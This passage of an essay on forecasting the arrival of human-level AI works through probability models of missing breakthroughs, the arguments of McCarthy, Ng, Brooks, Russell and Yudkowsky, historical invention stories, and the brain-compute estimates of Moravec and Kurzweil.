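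Real forecasters do not know k. In the last row of the table, every number from one to five is equally likely, so each figure is the average of the five above it. The average number of breakthroughs is three, but success within ten years is more than twice as likely as when exactly three are needed, because only one may be needed. The chance of still waiting after 50 years also rises, from 12% to 18%, because five may be needed.

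Not knowing how many breakthroughs are needed widens the forecast's range but hardly changes its median. If exactly three are needed, the median wait is about 27 years, with an 80% chance that it falls between 11 and 53 years. If the number is unknown, the median is about 26 years and the 80% range is 5 to 61 years.

This result depends on which numbers of breakthroughs the forecaster considers plausible. Adding ten as a possibility, as likely as each of the numbers from one to five, lowers the chance of success within 20 years from 40% to 33%. Adding zero instead raises it to 50%. Zero would mean that the ideas already exist but nobody has recognised that they are enough. That has some precedent, since most machine-learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s.

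Someone who thinks the basic techniques already exist should expect strong AI later if they learn that one is missing. But it is a mistake to conclude that a great deal must be missing because we do not know what is missing. An enthusiast can make the opposite mistake of expecting a new idea soon because that idea might be the only one needed.

### How wide should the range be?

The model also gives a way to test whether McCarthy's range was reasonable. Suppose only one discovery was missing and the median wait for it was his 40 years. The chance of its arriving within five years would be about 8%, so he was right to include such an early date. But the chance of waiting more than 500 years would be only about one in 5,800. To take 500 years seriously, McCarthy had to believe that many discoveries might be missing, as he did in 1972, or that each might take far longer than expected.

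McCarthy's unchanged range is harder to justify. If the chance of a breakthrough is the same every year, the expected wait stays the same until one comes, so someone could give the same answer in 1972 and 2004. But McCarthy did not know how long such discoveries take, and 32 years without one should have made him suspect they take longer than he had thought. Any important idea that did arrive in those years should have shortened the wait. The same range would be right at both dates only if these effects happened to cancel out.

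### What the model leaves out

Breakthroughs need not wait for one another. If researchers can work on all five at once, and each still takes ten years on average, the chance of having all of them within 20 years is

0.8647⁵ = 0.48,

or 48%, compared with 5% when they must come in sequence. Most real cases probably lie somewhere in between. A group studying vision does not have to wait for a group studying language, but both may be waiting for a better method of learning.

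The amount of effort also changes. If enough people and money enter the field to cut the average wait for a breakthrough from ten years to five, the chance of making three breakthroughs within 20 years rises from 32% to 76%. But more people do not always mean more ideas. McCarthy complained in his 1973 memo that mistaken ideas about method were keeping people who wanted to do theory away from the right problems.

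Some ideas are much harder to find than others. In *AI will be simple*, a recorded talk, McCarthy gave an example from the history of logic. Leibniz invented binary numbers but not the propositional calculus, a simple system for reasoning with "and", "or" and "not", which Boole invented about 150 years later. Boole did not go on to invent the predicate calculus, which can also handle "all" and "some". Gottlob Frege published that in 1879, roughly 30 years after Boole's first work on logic, so a prediction based on the wait for Boole would have been wrong by more than a century.

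McCarthy said that if AI took 200 years, the hardest part of the eventual textbook to write would be explaining why nobody had thought of it 200 years before. He believed that the missing ideas concerned things people do constantly but are bad at observing in themselves. A simple idea can therefore take a long time to find, so a forecaster cannot assume that the ideas that look hard will come last.

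Unequal average waits change the results less than working on the breakthroughs in parallel does, at least in moderate cases. Three breakthroughs that take 5, 5 and 20 years on average have a 38% chance of all arriving within 20 years, compared with 32% when each takes 10 years on average. The model also covers only the time until the last breakthrough. McCarthy's 0.3 of a Manhattan Project would still have to follow, and engineers might need years to build the machine and find enough computing power.

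### A long list of unsolved problems

Pessimists can make a stronger case by listing particular things that nobody knows how to make a machine do than by saying only that the method is unknown. If the list is long, human-level AI probably needs several new ideas, and in the model each extra idea makes an early date less likely.

McCarthy wrote several such lists. In *Robots* (1972), he asked what facts a robot must know about its situation, how it can foresee the results of its actions, how to represent its purposes, how it should decide what to do, and how it can make sense of the images from its camera. He also asked how people could be sure that intelligent robots would behave well. He wrote that researchers had made a start on all six problems but had solved none.

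McCarthy (1978) used the same kind of reasoning against Quasar Industries in *Statement on the State of the Art in Robotics*, which went through what a household robot would need. Nobody had built a two-armed body that could both handle objects and move around. No vision program could make out a guest's body reliably enough for a robot to take the guest's coat without hurting anyone. Movement control was not yet safe enough around children and animals. Common sense, such as knowing what to expect when there is thunder and the windows are open, was "very backward" and required "major breakthroughs". McCarthy thought it just conceivable that a small company was far ahead of a dozen research laboratories in one area, but Quasar would have had to be ahead in four or five.

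This forecast was based on the methods that were missing, and it was right. The breakthrough model also supports the reasoning. If a single ten-year breakthrough had been missing, Quasar would have had an 18% chance of finding it within two years, which is too high to justify calling the promise a fraud. If Quasar had needed to find five, one after another, the chance would have been about two in a million. Working on all five at once would have raised it to only about one in 5,000.

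It is hard to tell from a list of problems how many new ideas are needed, because one idea may solve several of them. Neural networks, for example, transformed speech recognition, vision and translation within a few years of each other. A forecaster who assumed that each field needed its own breakthrough would have overestimated the number required.

Other items may be problems for only one approach. In 2004 McCarthy's slides listed abilities that he thought any human-level machine must have, such as accepting new facts without a redesign, reasoning about what would have happened if things had gone differently, and handling vague ideas like the welfare of a chicken. But much of his research agenda concerned improvements to the situation calculus, a system of logic for describing the effects of actions. Chatbots based on neural networks later answered everyday questions about actions and their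 effects without those improvements.

McCarthy also said in the slides that bigger neural networks would not be enough. He expected imitating biology to work eventually, but only with a more general approach. He was partly right, since researchers added important inventions as well as size. One was the transformer, a 2017 network design that underlies today's large language models. But researchers needed far fewer separate solutions than his list suggested. Large language models can now discuss the chicken's welfare, and they can adjust a river-crossing puzzle when someone adds that one of the travellers can walk on water. McCarthy had used that example to show how hard it is for a program to absorb a new fact.

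Even an expert can describe a missing idea wrongly. In 2007, McCarthy thought Go programs were weak because they could not, as people do, divide a position into parts, analyse each part, and then consider how the parts affect one another. He called the weakness scandalous and was sure that researchers would overcome it sooner or later. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol nine years later, although nobody had programmed it to divide the board this way. McCarthy had correctly identified an unsolved problem, but his account of the solution would not have helped anyone predict when it would be solved.

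Lists of problems can also be too short, because researchers may not discover some problems until they have solved earlier ones. Strong AI would then arrive later than the list implies. The first generation of AI researchers, for example, learned how much common sense people use only after their programs had failed for lack of it.

A forecaster could have learned something about when human-level AI would arrive by counting the unsolved problems on McCarthy's 1972 list. Five remain if we exclude making robots behave well, since a machine could be intelligent without being safe. If each needed one breakthrough, in sequence and with an average wait of ten years, the chance of having them all was 5% by 1992 and 56% by 2022. With an average wait of 20 years, the chances fall to 0.4% and 11%. On either assumption, the forecaster would have been right to expect no human-level AI by 1992, although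 Minsky and others had expected it within a generation. But the forecast for 2022 depends mainly on how long a breakthrough takes, and a forecaster can't work that out from a list of unsolved problems.

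## Does an unknown method mean a distant invention?

Other inventions offer some evidence about how long a missing idea takes to arrive, and they came up often in a public argument about AI in the 2010s. Neural networks had begun to recognise images and speech well, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk were warning that intelligent machines could threaten humanity. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued this at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Several leading AI researchers replied that it was too early to worry because nobody knew how to build such a machine.

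### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had built AI systems at Google and was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu when he gave an interview in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* in February 2015. He compared working to stop AI from turning evil with working on overpopulation on Mars. People might colonise and crowd Mars in a few hundred years, he said, but nobody could do anything useful about it yet. Ng used the comparison for years. In a written version, *Chief Scientist at Baidu,Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat*, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

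Ng thought that human-level AI would take "significantly different algorithms and ideas than we have now". He pointed to machine translation, where the best systems had processed more text than anyone could read in a lifetime but translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. Ng concluded that people must learn by a very different method. He suggested that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, though he said he didn't know.

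The observation about translation was accurate, and machines still need far more text than people do. But it was weak evidence that good translation requires learning the way people do, since the neural networks that soon made machine translation fluent learned from even more text. In the interview, Ng moved from "we need different ideas" to "hundreds of years" without giving any reason to think that finding them would take that long.

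### Brooks's few hundred years

Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, co-founded the company that makes the Roomba robot vacuum. In *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014), he called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". He thought people were mistaking real progress in one part of AI for progress towards a machine that has intentions and understands the world.

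Brooks listed abilities that AI systems lacked. A neural network could label a picture of a cat, but it did not know that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders. It could not explain how it knew a fact or work out what would follow if that fact were false. A Roomba could find its way around a rearranged living room, but it did not know that houses or people exist. Nobody was seriously trying to connect a Roomba to a program with broad knowledge of the world, because the problems were enormous and poorly understood.

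Brooks also used aviation, but to warn against impatience. People had been flying winged machines for over a century before engineers got one to land on a branch, as birds do. Faster computers had helped a little, but most of the work was mathematical, such as understanding how a wing stalls. He expected a malevolent AI to require much harder innovations, and thought that with spectacular luck the next 30 years might produce AI "with the intentionality of a lizard".

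Brooks's essay cited Armstrong and Sotala's finding that past predictions of human-level AI were mostly guesses, and called the time scale "a completely open question". If it was completely open, he had no grounds for forecasting "most likely, centuries". The same month, in Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier said it was absurd to infer from accelerating progress that the goal was near when nobody knew how far away it was. Lanier was criticising enthusiasts, but his objection applies equally to Brooks's forecast that the goal was distant.

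Brooks (2017), in *[FoR&AI] The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, continued his criticism, complaining of hysteria about how powerful AI and robots would become and how quickly. Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017) lists an AI with values different from ours among the "things that are not going to happen". Brooks later wrote on his blog that the seventh sin was underestimating how long people take to adopt a technology after someone has demonstrated it.

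Within ten years of the 2014 essay, chatbots could compare cats with salamanders, explain an answer and reason about false premises, though their explanations were not always reliable. Brooks's doubts about robots have held up much better.

### Etzioni's poll

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to know how many experts shared the worry. In March 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent his one question to 193 of its fellows, who are senior researchers. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied.

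| Answer | Share | Number of fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and reported that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, was one of the 54 fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years", though he had been warning about the threat for years. Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about threats. They suggested that the same numbers could have supported the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable. Bostrom himself thought that researchers' typical estimates gave too little probability to late dates.

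The poll also did not measure how unsure the fellows were. Someone who gave superintelligence a 40% chance within 25 years would have had to tick the same box as someone who gave it 1%, though the two would disagree strongly about whether to worry. Etzioni replied that his article offered unique data and that time would tell. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. So far, only the ten-year answer can be checked. No fellow expected superintelligence that soon, and it had not arrived by March 2026.

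### The moonshine story

Russell's favourite historical example came from nuclear physics. On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". The next day the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, used the story against Brooks, arguing that a breakthrough may come hours, rather than centuries, after an authority denies it is possible.

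The dates are right, but the story leaves out what each man had in mind. Rutherford was talking about an experiment his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had done the year before, in which they split lithium atoms by firing protons at them. Each split released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than the energy of the proton that caused it. But at 500,000 electronvolts per proton, only about one proton in a hundred million split anything. The energy put in for each split was therefore

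500,000 × 100,000,000 = 50,000,000,000,000 electronvolts,

or about three million times what came out. Rutherford was right that this would never be a source of power, and it never has been. His mistake was to extend the conclusion to every way of transforming atoms, including ones nobody had tried.

Szilard's idea used neutrons, which have no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight, without anyone supplying more particles. Szilard patented the idea without knowing which element would do this, or whether any would, and spent years searching without success. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held the patent in secret, to say that the patent was no longer worth keeping. That week, chemists in Berlin were finding the first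 evidence that neutrons can split uranium.

In March 1939 Szilard confirmed that splitting uranium releases more neutrons. The first reactor ran in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's speech. So the "hours" in Russell's story cover only the wait for one idea, and it took more than five years to find out that the idea would work. A forecast of "centuries" in 1933 would still have been badly wrong. Brooks wrote in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026) that a new research idea usually takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes much longer. That rule of thumb fits this case better than his forecast for AI does.

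Russell wrote that the moonshine story did not prove AI would end the world, and that concern needed only a convincing argument for "a more-than-infinitesimal possibility". The story shows that a leading expert's confident dismissal can quickly be proved wrong, but not how often that happens.

### Fermi, the Wrights and a newspaper

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used more of these cases in *There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (2017). He argued that major inventions often seem decades away only five years before they appear, even to their inventors.

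One of Yudkowsky's examples is Enrico Fermi, who led the team that built the 1942 reactor. Yudkowsky writes that in 1939 Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible. The source is Szilard, who recalled that Fermi called the chance "remote" early that year. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi answered that ten per cent is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi was estimating an unknown fact, whether splitting uranium releases enough spare neutrons, and experiments began to settle it within weeks. His 10% estimate has a Brier score of 0.81, which is poor, but one such miss does not show that he was a bad forecaster. Yudkowsky also believed that Fermi said a year later that nuclear power was fifty years off, but he admits that he lost the source, so this report does not rely on that remark.

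The remark by Wilbur Wright has a better source, though a late one. At a dinner in Paris in November 1908, Wright said that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that people would not fly for fifty years. The brothers were flying in 1903. Other versions of the story have "not in our lifetime" or a thousand years, so the exact number is doubtful. Wright made the prediction at a low point, just after their 1901 glider had produced about a third of the lift they had calculated from published tables. That autumn they built a small wind tunnel, tested model wings and corrected the figures. Their 1902 glider flew well, and they started work on an engine.

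The best-known failed forecast came from outside the field. On 9 October 1903, two days after a piloted machine built by the scientist Samuel Langley had fallen into the Potomac River, the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take "from one million to ten million years". The writer based this on how long evolution takes to give a bird wings. The Wrights flew 69 days later. But much of the method was already known when the article appeared. One of Langley's steam-powered models had flown more than half a mile in 1896, and Wilbur had lectured to engineers in Chicago on the brothers' gliding experiments. The writer seems not to have consulted anyone who had read those lectures and so had good reason to expect powered flight within years.

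These cases support a narrower claim than the one Yudkowsky began with. The Wrights were pessimistic in 1901, but by early 1903 they were building a machine they expected to fly. Yudkowsky grants that Fermi also saw exactly how to build the reactor some months before it ran. People on the leading project could therefore see success coming a year or so ahead, while most outsiders could not. Yudkowsky explains that an invention depends on the best knowledge anyone has, but most experts judge by what they themselves know. He concludes that confident predictions are rarely possible more than a year or two ahead.

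### No fire alarm

Yudkowsky was arguing against people who wanted to wait for a clear sign before preparing for human-level AI. His title refers to a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported it 75% of the time. With two actors who ignored the smoke, students reported it 10% of the time, and in five of eight groups of three real students, nobody did. Yudkowsky thinks people were afraid of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm helps because everybody learns at once that leaving is socially acceptable. He expected no event in AI to have that effect before the end, because people could explain away any single achievement.

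He also thought that researchers wrongly treated the difficulty of their own work as evidence about when strong AI would arrive. He guessed that a graduate student with the tools of 2017 could do in a week almost anything that had been possible with neural networks five years earlier. Researchers at the frontier never notice this, because by then they have moved on to harder problems.

To show that confident long-range forecasts had little basis, Yudkowsky described a conference panel at which most of the famous researchers agreed that human-level AI was very far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing they were very confident could not be done within two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers: a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking them, and a score of 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, on which programs then scored 50% to 60%. Winograd schemas test whether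 a program can tell what a pronoun refers to, such as "it" in "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big."

Within months a program reached about 70%, and Yudkowsky thought the forecaster might be getting nervous. The forecast held, since the best systems were still near 70% when the two years ended in early 2019, but they reached 90% by the end of that year. This gives some support to both sides. The expert's model of the field was good enough for two years, but it would have failed badly over three, and the same panel had been confident about what would happen over decades.

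Katja Grace, who runs the research group AI Impacts, agreed with about half of the essay but thought it was wrong about fire alarms, including real ones (Grace 2021). She pointed to a filmed repeat of the smoke experiment in which people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. She thinks alarms mostly work by waking people up, making an unbearable noise, or letting an authority order everyone outside.

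Grace also argued that people often act on a danger without a single decisive event. Biologists agreed on limits for early genetic engineering after a few of them became worried about some experiments and argued with their colleagues. Many countries banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer after a smaller group investigated the problem and persuaded the US National Academy of Sciences. She accepted that fear of embarrassment slows this process, but she expected the evidence and the discussion to keep changing until human-level AI arrived. So someone who sees little danger has no reason to panic now just because there will be no alarm, but they should read the evidence as it comes in and correct for the fear of embarrassment.

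Events since then have mostly supported Grace's view. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, even though no agreed sign had appeared that human-level AI was near. But Yudkowsky also correctly predicted that people would go on disputing every sign, since many experts rejected the statement.

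### Inventions that stayed distant

Many inventions have taken much longer than experts expected. In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha, who was presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. Fusion joins light atoms together, as the sun does, and it had already powered the hydrogen bomb. In December 2022, 67 years later, a laboratory in California became the first to get more energy from a controlled fusion reaction than its lasers delivered to the fuel. The lasers delivered about 2 megajoules and the fuel released about 3, but running the lasers took about 300 megajoules from the grid. No commercial power station runs on fusion yet.

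Fusion is an awkward case for the argument that an unknown method means a distant invention. Physicists knew the principle from the start, but they lacked a way to keep a very hot gas in place for long enough. So an invention can be far off even when its method is known in outline. It can also be near when its inventors have lost hope, as flight was in 1901.

The lack of a known method did mean a long wait for an HIV vaccine. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS, and said she hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. Nobody knew how to make a vaccine against a virus that changes so quickly. More than forty years later, doctors have good drugs against HIV but no licensed vaccine.

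In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks scored the dated forecasts he had made eight and a half years earlier. The last companies working on the Hyperloop, a proposed high-speed transport system, had closed. Flying cars had become electric helicopters without wheels, and these were not in commercial service. He had predicted that no robot would help elderly people with several tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed, before 2028. By mid-2026 he had not seen a reliable demonstration of even one.

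This is a good record, but it looks better than it is because Brooks gave most of his forecasts as "no earlier than" dates, which are wrong only if the event happens sooner. He now considers his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, "wildly optimistic", yet he expects to mark both as correct when those years pass. Scoring forecasts this way favors pessimism, and collecting stories like Rutherford's has the opposite bias.

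### What the stories leave out

People remember Rutherford's remark because Szilard had his idea the next day. If the chain reaction had taken another two centuries, few people would now quote the speech. Stories about mistaken experts are subject to a selection effect, because they come from inventions that arrived, and the best ones from those that arrived almost at once.

A comment under Yudkowsky's essay gives a simple way to see the problem. Someone rolls a 20-sided die until it shows a 1. Before every roll, the correct forecast is that it will take 20 more rolls on average, and that is still the correct forecast just before the 1 comes up. The chance of success within the next five rolls is

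1 − (19/20)⁵ = 0.226,

or about 23%. If a hundred people each made this forecast, about 23 of them would look foolish within five rolls, and five of those would look foolish on the very next one. Somebody could fill a book with their stories although none of them had made a mistake.

The stories do bear on one useful question, which is how much an expert's failure to see a method should change a forecast. Suppose an invention has a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Suppose also that leading experts see no way to build 95% of the inventions that are further off than that, and 60% of those that are near. If the experts see no way to build this one, its chance of arriving within five years becomes

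(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.066,

or about 7%, hardly less than before. But if experts fail to see only 10% of the near inventions coming, the chance falls to about 1%, and their ignorance is strong evidence. Rutherford and Wilbur Wright show that the figure is above zero. To tell 10% from 60%, somebody would have to choose a set of inventions without knowing how they turned out.

### Studies of technology forecasts

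A few researchers have collected large numbers of old forecasts to see how many came true. In *The Accuracy of Technological Forecasts, 1890–1940* (1976), the historian George Wise gathered 1,556 predictions that Americans had published about 18 technologies and their effects. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. Predictions about the technologies themselves were more accurate than predictions about their effects on society, and experts were little more accurate than other people.

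In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright checked the list in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002). A panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts to be good and on time, but about 80% of those about computers and communications were correct, a much higher share than for the rest. Albright linked their success to the long, steady fall in the cost of computing. A 2013 study by Shannon Fye and colleagues found that technology forecasts were more accurate for the near future than for the distant future, and that quantitative methods performed better than qualitative ones.

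Studies of whole lists of forecasts point the opposite way from the stories about Rutherford and the Wrights: the most common error is predicting things that don't arrive on time. But these lists are biased, because most people who publish forecasts predict that something will happen, and newspapers have little reason to print that something won't. The studies are therefore good evidence of how often promised inventions fail to arrive on time, but much weaker evidence of how often a forecast of "not for fifty years" is wrong. None of them compares inventions that had a known method with those that didn't, and Ng's argument depends on that comparison.

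The studies are a reason to distrust any particular date, especially a distant one. They do not justify Ng's or Brooks's estimates of centuries, because even if inventions often arrive later than predicted, they can still arrive within decades. The 80% figure for computing gives little support to either side, because making computers cheaper is a different problem from learning how to make them intelligent.

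### Wait or prepare?

Much of the public argument was about what to do before anyone knew when strong AI would arrive. Ng's comparison with Mars combines two claims, that dangerous AI is very far off and that nobody can usefully work on it yet. People can accept one without the other. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) put human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did. It still called for research on the risks to begin at once, arguing that this research would take several decades.

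In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell made the same point with the example of an asteroid. If astronomers found one on course to hit the Earth in 2069, he wrote, nobody would wait until 2068 to begin work, since nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He also thought that Ng had chosen the wrong comparison, because nobody was trying to move billions of people to Mars, while companies were spending heavily to make AI more capable. He compared this effort with a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

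The asteroid analogy overstates the case for preparing, because the asteroid is certain to arrive on a known date. The model of missing breakthroughs, in which one to five are needed and each takes ten years on average, is a fairer test. Suppose that making human-level AI safe takes 20 years of work. If the work starts now, the chance that human-level AI arrives before it is finished is 40%. If the work starts in ten years, the chance is 57%. Even if all five breakthroughs are certain to be needed, waiting raises the risk from 5% to 18%.

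Waiting looks better if it makes the job easier. Suppose researchers will know enough about the machine in ten years that a group starting then needs only five years to finish. The chance of being too late is then 30%, compared with 40% for starting now. Ng's best argument for waiting is that if nobody knows how the machine will work, people may spend their early years making the wrong machine safe. This argument does not depend on the machine being centuries away.

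Etzioni later proposed a compromise: watching for warning signs, which he called canaries after the birds that miners used to detect gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on a discussion forum, objected that this works only if the signs appear early enough to do the work before human-level AI arrives. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that people who wanted to wait should have a schedule setting out what work to do and how long before the arrival to start it. He suspected that those without one were simply putting it off.

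Researchers soon showed that some of the work could begin. In 2017, two years after Ng's interview, a group from OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a neural network on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. OpenAI later used a version of it to make ChatGPT follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. This was productive work on steering AI at a time when most researchers still thought human-level AI was far off, though the method does not make a superintelligent machine safe. It was useful later because the group worked on neural networks, which turned out to be the technique that mattered. Trying to make the General Problem Solver safe in 1960 would have been much less useful.

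## Can the date be estimated without knowing the method?

Ng and Brooks estimated that human-level AI was centuries away, based on what machines still could not do. Other forecasters have tried to estimate the date without knowing the methods, using quantities they can measure, such as the price of computing, the number of years researchers have already tried, or the length of the tasks that AI systems can finish. These forecasts don't include an account of how human-level AI will work, but each depends on an assumption about how the missing techniques will arrive, and its dates are only as reliable as that assumption.

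### When will computers match the brain?

Turing had compared the storage of computers with guesses about the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, made the same comparison for speed. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started with the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers understood its job and had written programs that did something similar. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes

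1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1,000,000,000

instructions per second. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second. Moravec extended the trend in computer prices and found that a $1,000 machine would reach this speed in the 2020s.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing speed against Deep Blue, which played chess at a speed equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, or a thirtieth of that estimate. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction, and a tenth or a hundredth would have sounded just as plausible.

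The hardware forecast was nevertheless very good. A consumer graphics card released in 2022 at $1,600 could do about 8 × 10¹³ arithmetic operations per second, within a factor of two of the performance per dollar that Moravec had forecast.

Moravec needed one more assumption to turn a date for hardware into a date for AI. He stated it in *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter published online: "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power." On this view, researchers will find the missing techniques soon after they have computers fast enough to test them.

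Moravec had some evidence for this. From 1960 to 1990 computers became about 100,000 times as powerful, but AI researchers had to share their funding among more and more groups, so their typical machine stayed at about a million instructions per second. He blamed the lack of faster machines for the stagnation that Dreyfus and Lighthill had attributed to bad methods. Once researchers' computers began to improve quickly in the 1990s, programs started to read text, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country.

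He also noticed that faster computers changed which methods worked best. On slow machines, the best vision programs were tuned by hand. Machines a hundred times faster could run programs with so many adjustable settings that learning them from examples worked better than relying on a programmer's judgement. Something similar happened on a larger scale around 2012, when graphics chips made it practical to train big neural networks.

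McCarthy believed that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough for strong AI and only ideas were missing. In *ripples and puddles*, Moravec replied that this could seem plausible for reasoning but was "preposterous for sensing", since eyes and ears take in megabytes of data every second. He was right about sensing, but a computer that is too slow for one program can be fast enough for a better one, so the need for more speed does not show that speed alone is enough.

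By 2008 the fastest supercomputer could do 10¹⁵ operations per second, ten times Moravec's estimate for the brain, but nobody knew what program would make it intelligent. Moravec had expected supercomputers to reach the brain's speed before AI arrived. He thought nobody would tie up a machine costing tens of millions of dollars to do what a person could do, so AI would have to wait for cheap computers. In an exchange with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether funders could then speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest. AI companies later tried the first part, concentrating enormous amounts of computing in a few laboratories, and progress did speed up.

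### Kurzweil against Allen and Greaves

Kurzweil did a similar calculation in 2001 in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He counted connections instead of scaling up from the retina:

100 billion neurons × 1,000 connections × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶.

He expected $1,000 to buy this much computing by about 2023. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he used 10¹⁶ calculations per second for simulating what each brain region does and about 10¹⁹ for simulating every neuron in detail.

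Kurzweil's 2001 figure is 200 times Moravec's, but he argued that even very large errors would move the date by only a few years. This is true if computers keep improving as fast as he expected. If speed per dollar doubles every year, a 200-fold improvement takes less than eight years. If it doubles every two and a half years, which is closer to what happened, it takes 19 years. In 2023 a $1,000 computer was still a few hundred times too slow to reach his figure at ordinary precision, though the gap was smaller at the low precision that neural networks can use.

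Kurzweil called enough hardware "a necessary but not sufficient condition". He thought the most promising way to get the software was to scan a brain in fine detail and copy its design. He also expected computers to learn to read, and then to read all the world's literature, by the second decade of the century.

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves attacked this reasoning in *Technology Review*. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reproduces long extracts from their article and from Kurzweil's reply. Allen and Greaves said that Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns was only a claim that the past rate of progress would continue, and that such laws "work until they don't". They argued that running the software of 2011 faster would not be enough. Smarter software would require a scientific understanding of human cognition, and researchers were "just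 scraping the surface of this".

Allen and Greaves also thought that this understanding would get harder to extend, a problem they called the complexity brake. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them as saying that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find. They argued that scanning would not avoid the problem, because a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats this example.

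Kurzweil's main reply to Allen, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), was that a whole can be predictable even when its parts are not. Nobody can predict the path of one gas molecule, but the pressure of the gas follows a simple law. Similarly, he argued, individual inventions are unpredictable, but the price of computing falls steadily. When engineers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, for example, they moved to transistors and the price kept falling.

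This is a good defence of forecasts about computing, for which Kurzweil had a century of data. He had no such data on progress in understanding intelligence, and the comparison with a gas gives no reason to think that this progress follows a similar curve.

Kurzweil had a better argument against the complexity brake. The genome contains the brain's design, and he estimated that this design takes up only tens of millions of bytes once repetition is removed. A brain with 100 trillion connections must therefore consist largely of repeated patterns, whose details come from learning. The basic method of intelligence could be fairly short, but it might still be hard to find, as McCarthy's example of Boole and Frege shows.

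AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out Allen's argument premise by premise. Allen thought the software could come from understanding the brain, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch, and he judged each route unlikely to succeed by 2045. AI Impacts objects that he gave no measure of how fast any of them was progressing. Without estimates of the rate of progress and the distance remaining, slow progress toward a distant goal does not rule out arrival by a particular year.

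Researchers have since built capable machines from scratch, without the understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves thought necessary or the scanned brain that Kurzweil had hoped to copy. Training neural networks on text was closer to Kurzweil's plan to have computers read everything.

### The cost of training a brain-sized network

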